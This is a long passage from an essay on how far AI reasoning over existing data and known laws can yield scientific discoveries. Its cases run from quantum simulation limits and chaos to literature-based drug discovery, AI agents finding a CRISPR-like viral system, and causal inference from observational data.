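titotal wrote in 2023 that quantum computers would do nothing useful for many years, and a professor at the later conference expected no effect on the field in his lifetime. The machines have since improved. On July 30, IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq announced that they had simulated a quantum material beyond the reach of classical verification. In a separate study with the company Qedma, IBM followed the motion of up to 74 qubits under conditions where several leading classical methods gave inconsistent answers. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reports that IBM's scientists have challenged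 others to prove them wrong. These experiments follow how a quantum system changes over time and don't give the band gap of a new crystal. In November, researchers used a quantum computer for part of a simulation of more than a million atoms, which Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes as not quite a quantum triumph yet.

### Formal limits

Some limits apply to quantum computers too. QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, contains the problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which may itself be a quantum state. Alexei Kitaev proved in 1999 that estimating the lowest energy of a quantum system is QMA-hard if the interactions among small groups of particles can take any form. Most experts therefore expect that no efficient method works for every such system.

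Later proofs came closer to chemistry. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that an efficient formula for the exact functional of DFT would solve every problem in QMA. Skala's successors can therefore keep getting more accurate on real molecules, but probably cannot be both fast and exact for every conceivable system. In 2022 Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues proved that finding the lowest energy of ordinary electrons is QMA-hard when the problem specifies which orbitals the electrons may occupy. Their hard cases encode a computational puzzle in a peculiar choice of orbitals.

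As with protein folding, these theorems concern the worst cases. A material whose lowest-energy state is that hard to find would probably never settle into it, just as window glass never becomes a crystal. Chemists would then want to know about the state the material does reach.

In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a stronger result about the spectral gap, the difference between a system's lowest energy and the next one up. No algorithm can take a description of the interactions in an infinite two-dimensional grid of quantum particles and always determine whether there is a gap. The proof builds a computer program into the interactions, so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

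The theorem requires an infinite grid and specially designed interactions. For any finite piece of material, a computer could in principle calculate the gap. The infinite case still matters because physicists often study small grids and extrapolate. In systems like those in the proof, the gap can look stable as the grid grows and then vanish at an enormous size that nobody could have predicted.

### Chaos

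Sometimes the equations are easy to solve step by step, but small errors in the starting data ruin the result. Highfield recounts that Henri Poincaré found this around 1890 for three bodies attracting each other by gravity.

The planets are a well-studied case. According to the astronomer Jacques Laskar, an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. After t million years, an initial error d₀ has become roughly

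d₀ × 10^(t/10).

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. If astronomers measured the position ten million times more accurately, to 1.5 micrometres, they could forecast it for 170 million years instead of 100 million. Each further 10 million years of forecast requires another 3.3 bits of information about the starting position, which astronomers cannot get by reasoning.

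Weather forecasts fail much sooner. If errors double every two days, an error of 0.1 °C grows to 3.2 °C in ten days, and making the starting data a thousand times more accurate would add only 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and then spread to larger ones. A stronger reasoner might add some days by making better use of existing observations and correcting flaws in the models. After that, only better measurements would extend the forecast, and by less than their cost suggests.

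### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, treats every natural process as a computation. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that the computations in a brain or an AI are no more sophisticated than those in many natural systems. He therefore thinks that even a reasoner that knows a system's rules and starting point exactly cannot generally skip to the outcome and has to work through the steps as the system does. He calls this computational irreducibility and concludes that AI will never completely solve science.

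He illustrates it with a cellular automaton. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how the pattern develops, then used it to continue new ones. It predicted the simple parts correctly but the complicated parts only roughly, and further training seemed unlikely to help much.

The experiment is weak evidence about a much stronger reasoner, because the network was tiny by current standards. The principle is also a conjecture. The nearest proven result concerns an automaton called Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting it is as hard as any problem in P, so even a vast number of parallel processors probably couldn't shorten the calculation much.

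A computer can also simulate an irreducible process faster than it happens, if each computed step takes less time than the real one. For example, it can follow the planets through billions of years in a few months without skipping any steps. The argument from irreducibility is stronger for electrons, because simulating their motion takes longer than the motion itself. Wolfram himself accepts that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that we can predict with little effort, and thinks that AI could help to find them.

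### When an approximate answer is enough

One commenter on titotal's 2023 essay asked whether physicists would still be using GW in a century. Another noted that AlphaFold had beaten earlier approximations to a problem with similarly complicated equations. titotal replied that problems in different fields need not be equally difficult, and that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. Such a limit must exist, but nobody knows where it is for band gaps. The methods of 2025 and 2026 show that it was well beyond the accuracy physicists could reach with little computation in 2023.

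Many useful questions also don't need precise answers. Nobody can calculate where Mercury will be in a billion years, but Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated about 2,500 possible futures of the solar system and found that Mercury's orbit becomes dangerously elongated in about 1% of them. Climate scientists can estimate how warm an average July will be decades from now without forecasting any single day's weather.

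Materials scientists use rough calculations to choose what to make. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate materials have the properties they want. A quick calculation that keeps 90% of the good candidates and rejects 90% of the others leaves 90 good ones among 1,080. A slower method with the same error rates, if its mistakes are independent of the first method's, leaves 81 good ones among 180. Together, the two rough methods raise the share of good candidates from 1% to 45%, and the laboratory has to make 180 materials instead of 10,000.

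For some materials, calculations still can't give even a rough answer. Großmann and colleagues found that self-consistent GW predicts no band gap for copper selenide, although the measured gap is 1.2 eV. They suspect that the electrons interact too strongly for the method to handle, and that real samples are too disordered for calculations that assume a perfect crystal. A stronger reasoner might find a better approximation for such cases, but that is uncertain.

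Predicting that a material could exist is also easier than making it. titotal describes Gnome, a Google project that used machine learning and DFT to list 2.2 million crystals that should be stable. Of these, 736 matched structures that experimenters had found independently. The calculations used the least computationally demanding kind of DFT and ignored temperature, so nobody knows how many of the rest would be stable in practice, and knowing a crystal's structure isn't enough to know how to produce it. An automated laboratory then reported making 43 new materials from computed predictions. Another team re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of them was new, because the laboratory had misidentified most of the materials and the others were already known.

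## What has been discovered by reanalysing existing data?

Calculating from known laws is one way to avoid a new measurement. Another is to search published papers and archived measurements for something everyone has missed. Researchers were doing this long before they had capable AI, so some of their finds have had decades to succeed or fail.

### Fish oil, magnesium and papers that did not cite each other

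In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. He did no experiments. He combined two sets of published findings:

1. Fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump, and makes blood vessels less prone to constrict.
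2. In Raynaud's patients, the blood is often too viscous, the platelets clump too easily and the vessels constrict too readily, so changes in the opposite direction might help.
3. Fish oil might therefore relieve the syndrome.

Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by combining 25 articles about fish oil with 34 about the syndrome. No citation linked the two sets of articles, and he found no earlier paper that proposed the treatment. He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge".

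The inference has the form "A changes B, and B affects C", which gives a reason to test A on C but doesn't prove that A affects C. Suppose each link has a 70% chance of holding in real patients. A single route from fish oil to relief then has a 49% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of three independent routes works is about 87%. But Swanson's routes aren't independent, since they all start from the same fatty acids in the blood. Even a real effect might also be too small to matter.

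Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran the first controlled trial of fish oil for Raynaud's, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take either olive oil or 12 capsules of fish oil a day. They concluded that fish oil delays attacks in people who have Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who have it because of another disease. Among patients with Raynaud's on its own, cold exposure stopped triggering attacks in 5 of 11 on fish oil and 1 of 9 on olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, a difference at least this large in its favour would arise about 12% of the time.

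Swanson cited the trial to support his main point, that unconnected literatures are a potential source of new knowledge. The trial is modest evidence that the treatment works, and doctors still usually prescribe drugs that relax the blood vessels. Kremer had been testing fish oil on arthritis patients since the mid-1980s, so the Albany group may have reached the idea without Swanson.

In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect links between magnesium and migraine. For example, magnesium acts somewhat like the calcium-blocking drugs that some doctors used against migraine. But a German doctor had already written in 1973 about treating migraine with a magnesium salt, and in 1985 the physiologist Burton Altura had argued that magnesium's effect on calcium might make it useful against migraine.

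Two 1996 trials of magnesium for preventing migraine had different results. In one trial of 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo. In the other, which had 69 patients and used a slightly lower dose, about 29% of patients in each group improved. American neurologists rated magnesium "probably effective" in 2012. Researchers had found a plausible treatment in the existing literature, but even new trials left doubt about how well it worked.

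Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser turned the method into a program called Arrowsmith. In 1996 they used it to look for mechanisms behind reports that oestrogen protects women from Alzheimer's disease, and found several plausible ones. The links in published papers made oestrogen treatment look promising, but a 2003 trial of about 4,500 women aged 65 or over found that taking oestrogen with progestin roughly doubled their risk of dementia.

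### An arthritis drug for COVID-19

The best-confirmed discovery from published literature dates from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The London company BenevolentAI had built a database of relationships between drugs, proteins and diseases, much of it extracted from papers by machine learning. In February 2020 Peter Richardson and colleagues searched it for approved drugs that might keep the virus out of lung cells. They chose to target AAK1, an enzyme that helps cells take in viruses. The database contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors, including 47 approved drugs, six of which inhibited the enzyme strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects, so they proposed baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

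The largest trial of baricitinib, run in Britain, enrolled 8,156 patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 12.4% of those given baricitinib had died, compared with 13.6% of those not given it. That is about one death avoided for every 80 patients treated, a difference that only a very large trial could detect.

Other drugs that reduce inflammation also lowered the death rate, so baricitinib probably works mainly through its known effect on the immune system and less through the mechanism that led the search to it. Many other computer searches in 2020 proposed drugs for COVID-19, but very few of those drugs proved useful.

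### Thermoelectric materials from the words in abstracts

Swanson read the articles himself, but in 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan, Anubhav Jain and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory searched for hidden links with almost no human reading. They trained a simple neural network on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. The network learned to predict which words appear near each other, and in doing so assigned each word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, even if no abstract contains both.

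The team then ranked materials by how closely their embeddings matched that of the word "thermoelectric". Thermoelectric materials turn a temperature difference into electricity. One high-ranking compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, often appeared near words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which are also common in papers about good thermoelectrics. Swanson made the same kind of inference, but from three strong intermediate links instead of thousands of weak ones.

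The quality of a thermoelectric material is

zT = S²σT / κ,

where S is the voltage it produces per degree of temperature difference, σ is its electrical conductivity, T is the temperature and κ is its thermal conductivity. From about 7,700 compounds that no abstract had mentioned alongside thermoelectrics, the team took the ten with the best match and compared their calculated values of S²σ. The average was 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. But this leaves out κ, and a material that conducts heat too well is useless however high its S²σ. The values also came from the kind of approximate quantum calculation that often gets band gaps wrong. The team made none of the ten materials.

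They also tested the method retrospectively, by retraining the network on abstracts up to each of 18 cutoff years and checking which materials researchers went on to study. A material in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a random unstudied one to appear in a paper on thermoelectrics within five years. It was only three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, so much of the network's advantage came from favouring materials with a band gap, which every specialist knows to do. One success was the compound CuGaTe₂, which reached the top five with a cutoff four years before researchers reported in 2012 that it is an excellent thermoelectric.

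This test measures what researchers chose to study, and many materials they study turn out to perform poorly. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans showed in 2023 that such predictions improve greatly when a model also includes which scientists work on which topics. They concluded that the models succeed partly by predicting what scientists will think of next. Such a method can bring a discovery forward by a few years but will tend to miss discoveries that nobody is close to making.

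### Astronomical archives

Astronomers have an easier time with old data, because a telescope also records things in its field of view that nobody was looking for. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues found the first known fast radio burst, which lasted a few milliseconds, in recordings that the Parkes telescope in Australia had made in 2001. The lower frequencies had arrived later than the higher ones, by an amount that suggested a source far outside our galaxy.

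The recording was not enough to convince everyone. Parkes had also picked up other signals with a similar pattern, which astronomers eventually traced to people opening the doors of microwave ovens at the observatory. Most astronomers accepted the bursts as real only after a team reported four more in 2013. Lorimer's interpretation was correct, but an ideal reasoner with only one event would also have had to take interference seriously.

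Matteo Paz searched a far larger archive while still at high school, working with astronomers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). NASA's NEOWISE spacecraft photographed the whole sky in infrared light for more than ten years, mainly to find asteroids, and recorded nearly 200 billion detections. Paz's program, VARnet, looks for objects whose brightness changes. He trained it partly on simulated objects. On real objects, it scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and it takes less than 53 microseconds per object. In 2025 Caltech reported that VARnet had found about 1.5 million potential new objects.

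Some of these potential discoveries may be false alarms. The mission's main catalogue lists about 750 million sources, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 750,000 spurious candidates. Astronomers can remove many of these by checking other archives, but they often need a spectrum from another telescope to find out what a variable object is.

David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for unusual objects. They trained a neural network to rank 99.6 million small images by how unusual they looked, correcting it as they went. The ranking took about two and a half days. They then inspected the highest-ranked images and confirmed more than 1,300 anomalies, more than 800 of which did not appear in the scientific literature. Most were merging galaxies and other objects of known kinds, though a few dozen fitted no category.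 The images alone were enough to confirm most of the finds, but astronomers had lacked the time to look at every image.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini. Some agents propose hypotheses, while others criticise them, compare them in pairs and rank them. The best-known test concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of bacterial DNA that spread using phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Biologists had found the same cf-PICIs in many bacterial species and didn't know how they got there, since most phages can infect only a few species.

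José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had already worked out in the laboratory how cf-PICIs spread to many bacterial species, but had not published the result. A cf-PICI makes its own shell to carry its DNA, then attaches tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so a cf-PICI that can use many kinds of tail can spread to many species. The team asked the co-scientist the same question, and within two days it produced five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's unpublished result.

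Most of the answer was already in print. A 2023 paper by the same group had reported that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages. The remaining step was to realise that these phages could infect different bacterial species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system put them together, which is what Swanson did with fish oil. The existing literature was therefore enough to make the right hypothesis the leading one, but experiments were still needed to show that it was right and the other four were not.

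The test was better than most because the answer could not have been in the model's training data. But it was one question, chosen by people who knew it had a neat answer.

### A CRISPR-like pattern in viral DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's biology laboratory announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages by reanalysing raw sequences. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why such systems can go unnoticed in public databases. The databases double in size every four years and hold far too many sequences for experts to read. Ordinary software sorts the sequences by features that its designers chose in advance, so it misses other kinds of anomalies.

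*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team had AI agents search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search covered 1.9 billion protein clusters and ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. The main find came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

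The system, which the team calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long. The array resembles those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but it lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR. Constantin reports laboratory tests showing that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In older published data on one phage, up to 8% of the viral RNA came from the array 15 minutes after the phage entered its host. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

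Biologists disputed how much of a discovery this was. The enzyme was known from earlier studies. In a widely shared post, one biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising MIT Technology Review).

The history of CRISPR only partly supports this view. Japanese researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 three groups compared the sequences between the repeats with public databases and found that some matched phages, which suggested that bacteria keep a record of past infections. One group, led by Francisco Mojica, checked about 4,500 of these sequences and matched only 88, because biologists had sequenced so few phages. An experiment confirmed the idea in 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. The central insight about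 what CRISPR does came from existing data, but it took 18 years and many newly sequenced phages. No one knows whether today's databases contain a similar clue to the function of ART.

The other dispute is about priority. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the same pattern. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human guidance than the company's description suggests. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level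 direction". *Media Monitor* reports that Mestre also wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, and that the company denies this.

Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of results. If he is right and the two groups worked independently, then two separate searches found the same pattern in public sequences. That would strengthen the case for existing data and weaken the case for needing an AI, though the agents took less than a day. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who says such systems are good at grunt work "when orchestrated by experts in the field", and points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

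### How often do such searches succeed?

These cases show that scientists overlook useful information in existing data, sometimes for decades. Together with the protein structures that researchers derived from sequence databases, they put the first half of the weak version of the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Because these cases are all successes, they provide little evidence about how many open problems existing data could solve.

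Suppose a program examines 1,000 possible links between drugs and diseases, of which 20 are real. If it accepts 80% of the real links and 5% of the others, it proposes 16 real links and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of its proposals are right. If researchers publish only the proposals that later tests confirm, readers will see the 16 successes but none of the failures, and cannot tell how often the program is wrong.

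One way to measure a hit rate is to give a program only older papers and check its predictions against later discoveries, as Tshitoyan's team did. In 2014 researchers from IBM and Baylor College of Medicine gave a program only papers published up to 2003 and used it to predict which enzymes of a certain class might modify p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Biologists identified nine such enzymes over the following decade, and the program had picked out seven of them. Some of the team later confirmed another candidate, NEK2, in the laboratory. However, in this kind of study a correct prediction counts as wrong if nobody has tested it, and researchers tend to test enzymes that already look promising from the literature.

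Prospective tests, in which researchers make their predictions before doing the experiments, are better evidence but usually very small. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked Google's co-scientist for ways to treat scarring of the liver. He tested drugs against the three kinds of target it suggested and two he had chosen himself. Drugs for two of the system's three targets reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue, while drugs for his own two did not. If all five targets had been equally promising, both successes would have been among the system's three 30% of the time.

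A prediction from existing data can also pass an early test and fail a later one. In 2011 a Stanford team that included Marina Sirota, Joel Dudley and Atul Butte compared published measurements of gene activity in 100 diseases with the effects of 164 drugs on gene activity, looking for drugs whose effects were the opposite of a disease's. The epilepsy drug topiramate looked promising for inflammatory bowel disease, and it reduced inflammation in rats. Three years later, other researchers examined existing insurance records of patients with the disease and found that those who took topiramate had no fewer flare-ups.

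### Discoveries and false statements in language models

The same trade-off between discoveries and false alarms applies to language models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relates a model's capacity for discovery to the facts that appear exactly once in its training data, which the paper calls monofacts. The paper studies overall rates and does not trace individual discoveries to particular documents.

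The idea comes from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 30% of the animals in a survey belong to species that the survey recorded only once, there is roughly a 30% chance that the next animal will belong to a species the survey has not recorded. Similarly, a training set with many monofacts (facts that appear only once) comes from a field in which much remains unseen. A well-calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, will give statements it has never seen a share of its probability similar to the share of monofacts. Some of these statements will be discoveries and others will be false.

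Uzunoglu and colleagues assume that each plausible new statement has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. Among these statements, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods must then lie between

α / (1 − α) and β / (1 − β).

If every plausible statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce one falsehood for each discovery, and if the chance is 10%, it will produce nine. It can improve the ratio by making safer statements, but these are less surprising.

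The team tested the theory on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. For materials, they trained the models on the November 2024 version of a public database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. For genetics, the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of cell. The team varied the share of monofacts from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same.

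In both fields and for both models, discoveries rose steadily with the share of monofacts. Letting a model reason for longer raised its success rate but did not remove this dependence on the data. In a test on unseen materials from the 2024 database, both correct and false formulas became more common. The pattern disappeared when the team trained a model on the same examples three or five times, because its confidence then matched its accuracy less well. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse on materials, and monofacts about DNA did not help them there.

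These results suggest that a model's discoveries depend on what its training data contain as well as on how well it reasons. But the models were small, and a much stronger reasoner might depend on the data differently. The discoveries were also modest. The models received the chemical elements, the desired properties and an outline of the crystal structure, and had to supply the exact formula of a material that someone else had already added to the database. In one version of the test, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a success if any of 16 answers was correct. A chemist who didn't already know the formula would still have to find out which answer was correct, by calculation or by making the materials.

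## When do existing data lack the answer?

Some searches of old data fail because the data would look the same whichever answer was true. In these cases, a stronger reasoner does no better than a weaker one unless it can add an assumption from outside the data or make a new kind of observation. The simplest examples concern cause and effect.

### Two genes that agree 80% of the time

Let X and Y record whether two genes are active in a cell, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Each is 1 in half of the cells, and they agree in 80%. At least three causal models fit these figures exactly:

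- X causes Y. X is a coin toss, and Y copies it 80% of the time.
- Y causes X in the same way.
- A hidden common cause drives both. It is a coin toss, and X and Y each copy it, independently, 88.7% of the time. They then agree with probability 0.887² + 0.113², or about 0.8.

The models differ only when a biologist intervenes, for example by switching one of the genes on.

| Model | Chance that Y is 1 in cells where X happens to be 1 | Chance that Y is 1 after we set X to 1 | Chance that X is 1 after we set Y to 1 |
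|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Common cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models give any set of passive observations the same probability, so observing even a billion cells would not change the odds. But if X causes Y, each cell in which the biologist switches X on provides about 0.28 bits of evidence for that model. About 24 such cells would typically raise its probability from 50% to 99%.

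The passive observations still limit the possible answers. X was already 1 in half of the cells, and Y was 1 in 80% of those, so that half contributes 0.4 to the chance that Y is 1 after we set X to 1. Nobody has seen what Y would do in the other half if we set X to 1, so that half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The chance is therefore between 0.4 and 0.9, whatever the causal structure. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind.

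Observational data underdetermine the effects of interventions for almost all causal models, according to a 2022 theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026). "Almost all" means that a model with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being an exception. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing information. In one family of models with n variables, a short description of fixed length can cover everything that observation reveals, but describing the effects of interventions takes a number of bits that grows as n². This family is a worst case, but the gap remains even with infinite observational data.

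### Computation cannot add information about the world

Let W be an unknown fact about the world, D the data, and R the result of any calculation on D. The mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which D reduces our uncertainty about W. The data-processing inequality states that

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D).

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) gives a short proof. We can split the information that D and R jointly carry about W in two ways:

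I(W; D) + I(W; R | D) = I(W; R) + I(W; D | R).

The term I(W; R | D) is the information R adds about W for someone who already has D. It is zero because R was calculated from D. Since I(W; D | R) can't be negative, I(W; R) can't exceed I(W; D). If W is the direction of the arrow between the two genes, I(W; D) = 0 for passive observations, so no analysis of them can reveal the direction. Simulating the cell wouldn't help either, because the programmer would have to choose the arrow's direction to write the simulation.

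The inequality sets an upper limit on what can be learned from D, but scientists may be far below that limit, so AI could still make discoveries in old data, though people sometimes cite the inequality to argue otherwise. D includes everything the reasoner has, and two data sets can be informative together even if each is useless alone, like an encrypted file and its key. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of calculation. Finzi and colleagues point out that it seems to imply that synthetic (computer-generated) data have no value for training, yet such data do improve models.

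### Inferring causes without an experiment

Researchers often do infer causes from existing records, by adding an assumption that separates the rival models.

In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident sets X for reasons unrelated to Y. When Wales introduced a shingles vaccine in 2013, only people born on or after September 2, 1933 could get it. Almost nobody born a week before the cutoff received the vaccine, compared with 47% of those born just after it. Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues used health records to compare the two groups. They reported in 2025 that vaccination lowered the chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a wide margin of error, from 0.6 to 7.1 points. They had to assume that nothing else relevant to dementia changed at the cutoff.

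Genetic variants can play the same role, because a child inherits a largely random selection of each parent's variants. Suppose a variant raises the share of cells with X active from 40% to 60%. If X causes Y as in the example, the share with Y active rises from 44% to 56%. Dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, which is the true effect of switching X on (0.8 − 0.2). If Y causes X, or a common cause drives both, the share with Y active stays the same.

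Benjamin Voight and colleagues used this method in 2012 to study HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. If HDL itself were protective, one variant that raises it should have lowered carriers' risk of a heart attack by 13%, but their risk was practically the same as everyone else's. The method assumes that the variant affects the outcome only through the suspected cause, which is often doubtful because many variants have several effects.

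Random noise can also reveal the direction of causation. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and Y equals X plus either 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Whatever X is, Y has two equally likely values. But if Y is 0, X must be 0, while if Y is 2, X could be 1 or 2. So we can describe Y as a function of X plus independent noise, but we can't describe X as a function of Y plus independent noise. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) proves that such a description rarely works in both directions, and proposes taking the direction that works as the causal one.

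The two genes are one of the rare exceptions. When each variable is 1 exactly half the time, the description works equally well in both directions, so the method can't determine which gene is the cause. If X were instead active in only 30% of cells and Y still copied it with a 20% error rate, guessing X from Y would be wrong 37% of the time when Y is 1 and 10% of the time when Y is 0. Because these errors depend on Y, the method would identify X as the cause. *Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model* (2014) extends this approach to networks of many variables.

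A biologist could reasonably object that Y might cause X with exactly those unequal error rates. The data can't rule this out. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls additive noise "a very substantive assumption" and considers it less natural for discrete variables such as these.

Background knowledge is often more persuasive. If we know that X happened before Y, then Y didn't cause X. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a shared genetic cause might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the risk, a shared cause could explain it only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of such a factor. Scientists settled the question without randomly assigning anyone to smoke, so existing data can sometimes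 be enough despite the theorem. A stronger reasoner could probably find many more natural experiments and arguments of this kind in old records.

### Is the shortage in the data or in the reasoning?

Researchers rarely know in advance whether a data set contains the answer. They can get some evidence by changing first the amount of data and then the method, each time keeping the other fixed.

| Does more data help the same method? | Does a better method help on the same data? | Likely shortage |
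|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Data of the same kind |
| No | Yes | Reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | A different kind of data, or a method nobody has tried |

Ahdritz and colleagues made the first comparison when they retrained AlphaFold 2's design on fewer protein structures. Protein–ligand prediction shows signs of both shortages.

The test can mislead. More data can make an answer easier to compute even when the existing data already contained it, as with the hidden clique of friends. A much stronger method might also succeed where several others have failed. Researchers can set a limit for every method by repeating the measurement. If two runs of the same experiment agree only roughly, no method can match a single run more closely than the noise allows.

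### Genetic variants and height

A genome-wide association study compares many people's DNA at positions where people commonly differ, and tests each position for a link with a trait. Height suits such studies well because it is easy to measure. According to family studies, genes account for about 80% of the variation in height.

Three of the first large studies, with more than 50,000 samples between them, found genetic variants that explained only about 5% of the variation in height, according to the review *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* puts the figure at about 10% for a study in 2010. Later studies used broadly the same method on many more people, up to 5.4 million in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022).

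| Year | People | Associations found | Variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | over 50,000 | 54 | 5% |
| 2010 | over 180,000 | 180 | 10% |
| 2014 | 250,000 | 697 | 16% |
| 2018 | 700,000 | 3,290 | 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

The last study found nearly all of what common variants contribute to height in people of European ancestry, so adding more people of that ancestry would reveal little more about those variants. In people of other ancestries, the same 12,111 variants explained only 10–20% of the variation in height.

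The method of analysis also mattered, although from this table alone the shortage seems to have been one of data. In 2018 Louis Lello, Stephen Hsu and colleagues fitted all the variants together, using a technique that sets most of the effects to zero, instead of testing each variant separately and keeping those that passed a strict threshold. With data on about 450,000 people, their predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with actual height, which corresponds to 42% of the variation. Explaining about as much with the standard list of associations took data on 5.4 million people.

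This strongly supports the view that better reasoning can replace data, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. Lello's team had each person's full record, while Yengo's team had to combine summaries from many studies. Yengo's team also wanted to locate the variants, which takes more evidence than predicting height.

Rare variants are a clearer case of missing data. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, searched 447,461 complete genomes from the UK Biobank and checked the results in 225,515 people from an American study. One variant they found, an insertion of a single DNA letter, changes height by about 3.8 cm. About 0.014% of chromosomes carry it, so the British sample contains roughly 125 copies and supplies about 47 bits of evidence for the effect. A sample of 10,000 people would contain about three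 copies and supply about one bit, far too little to single it out from hundreds of millions of other candidate variants. Most older studies couldn't have found it at any sample size, because they measured only common variants and inferred the others.

Hawkes and colleagues report that 97% of the rare variants they confirmed for height lie within 100,000 DNA letters of a known common one, though 44% of the genome lies that close. Within 35,000 letters, the figures are 85% of the rare variants and 21% of the genome, so the overlap is greater than chance would produce. The older studies had found many of the right regions without showing which variants or genes in them matter.

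People usually inherit neighbouring genetic variants together. If two variants always occur together in a sample, no analysis of that sample can show which one affects height, however many people take part. Researchers can find out by studying a population in which the two sometimes occur separately, or by editing one of them in an experiment.

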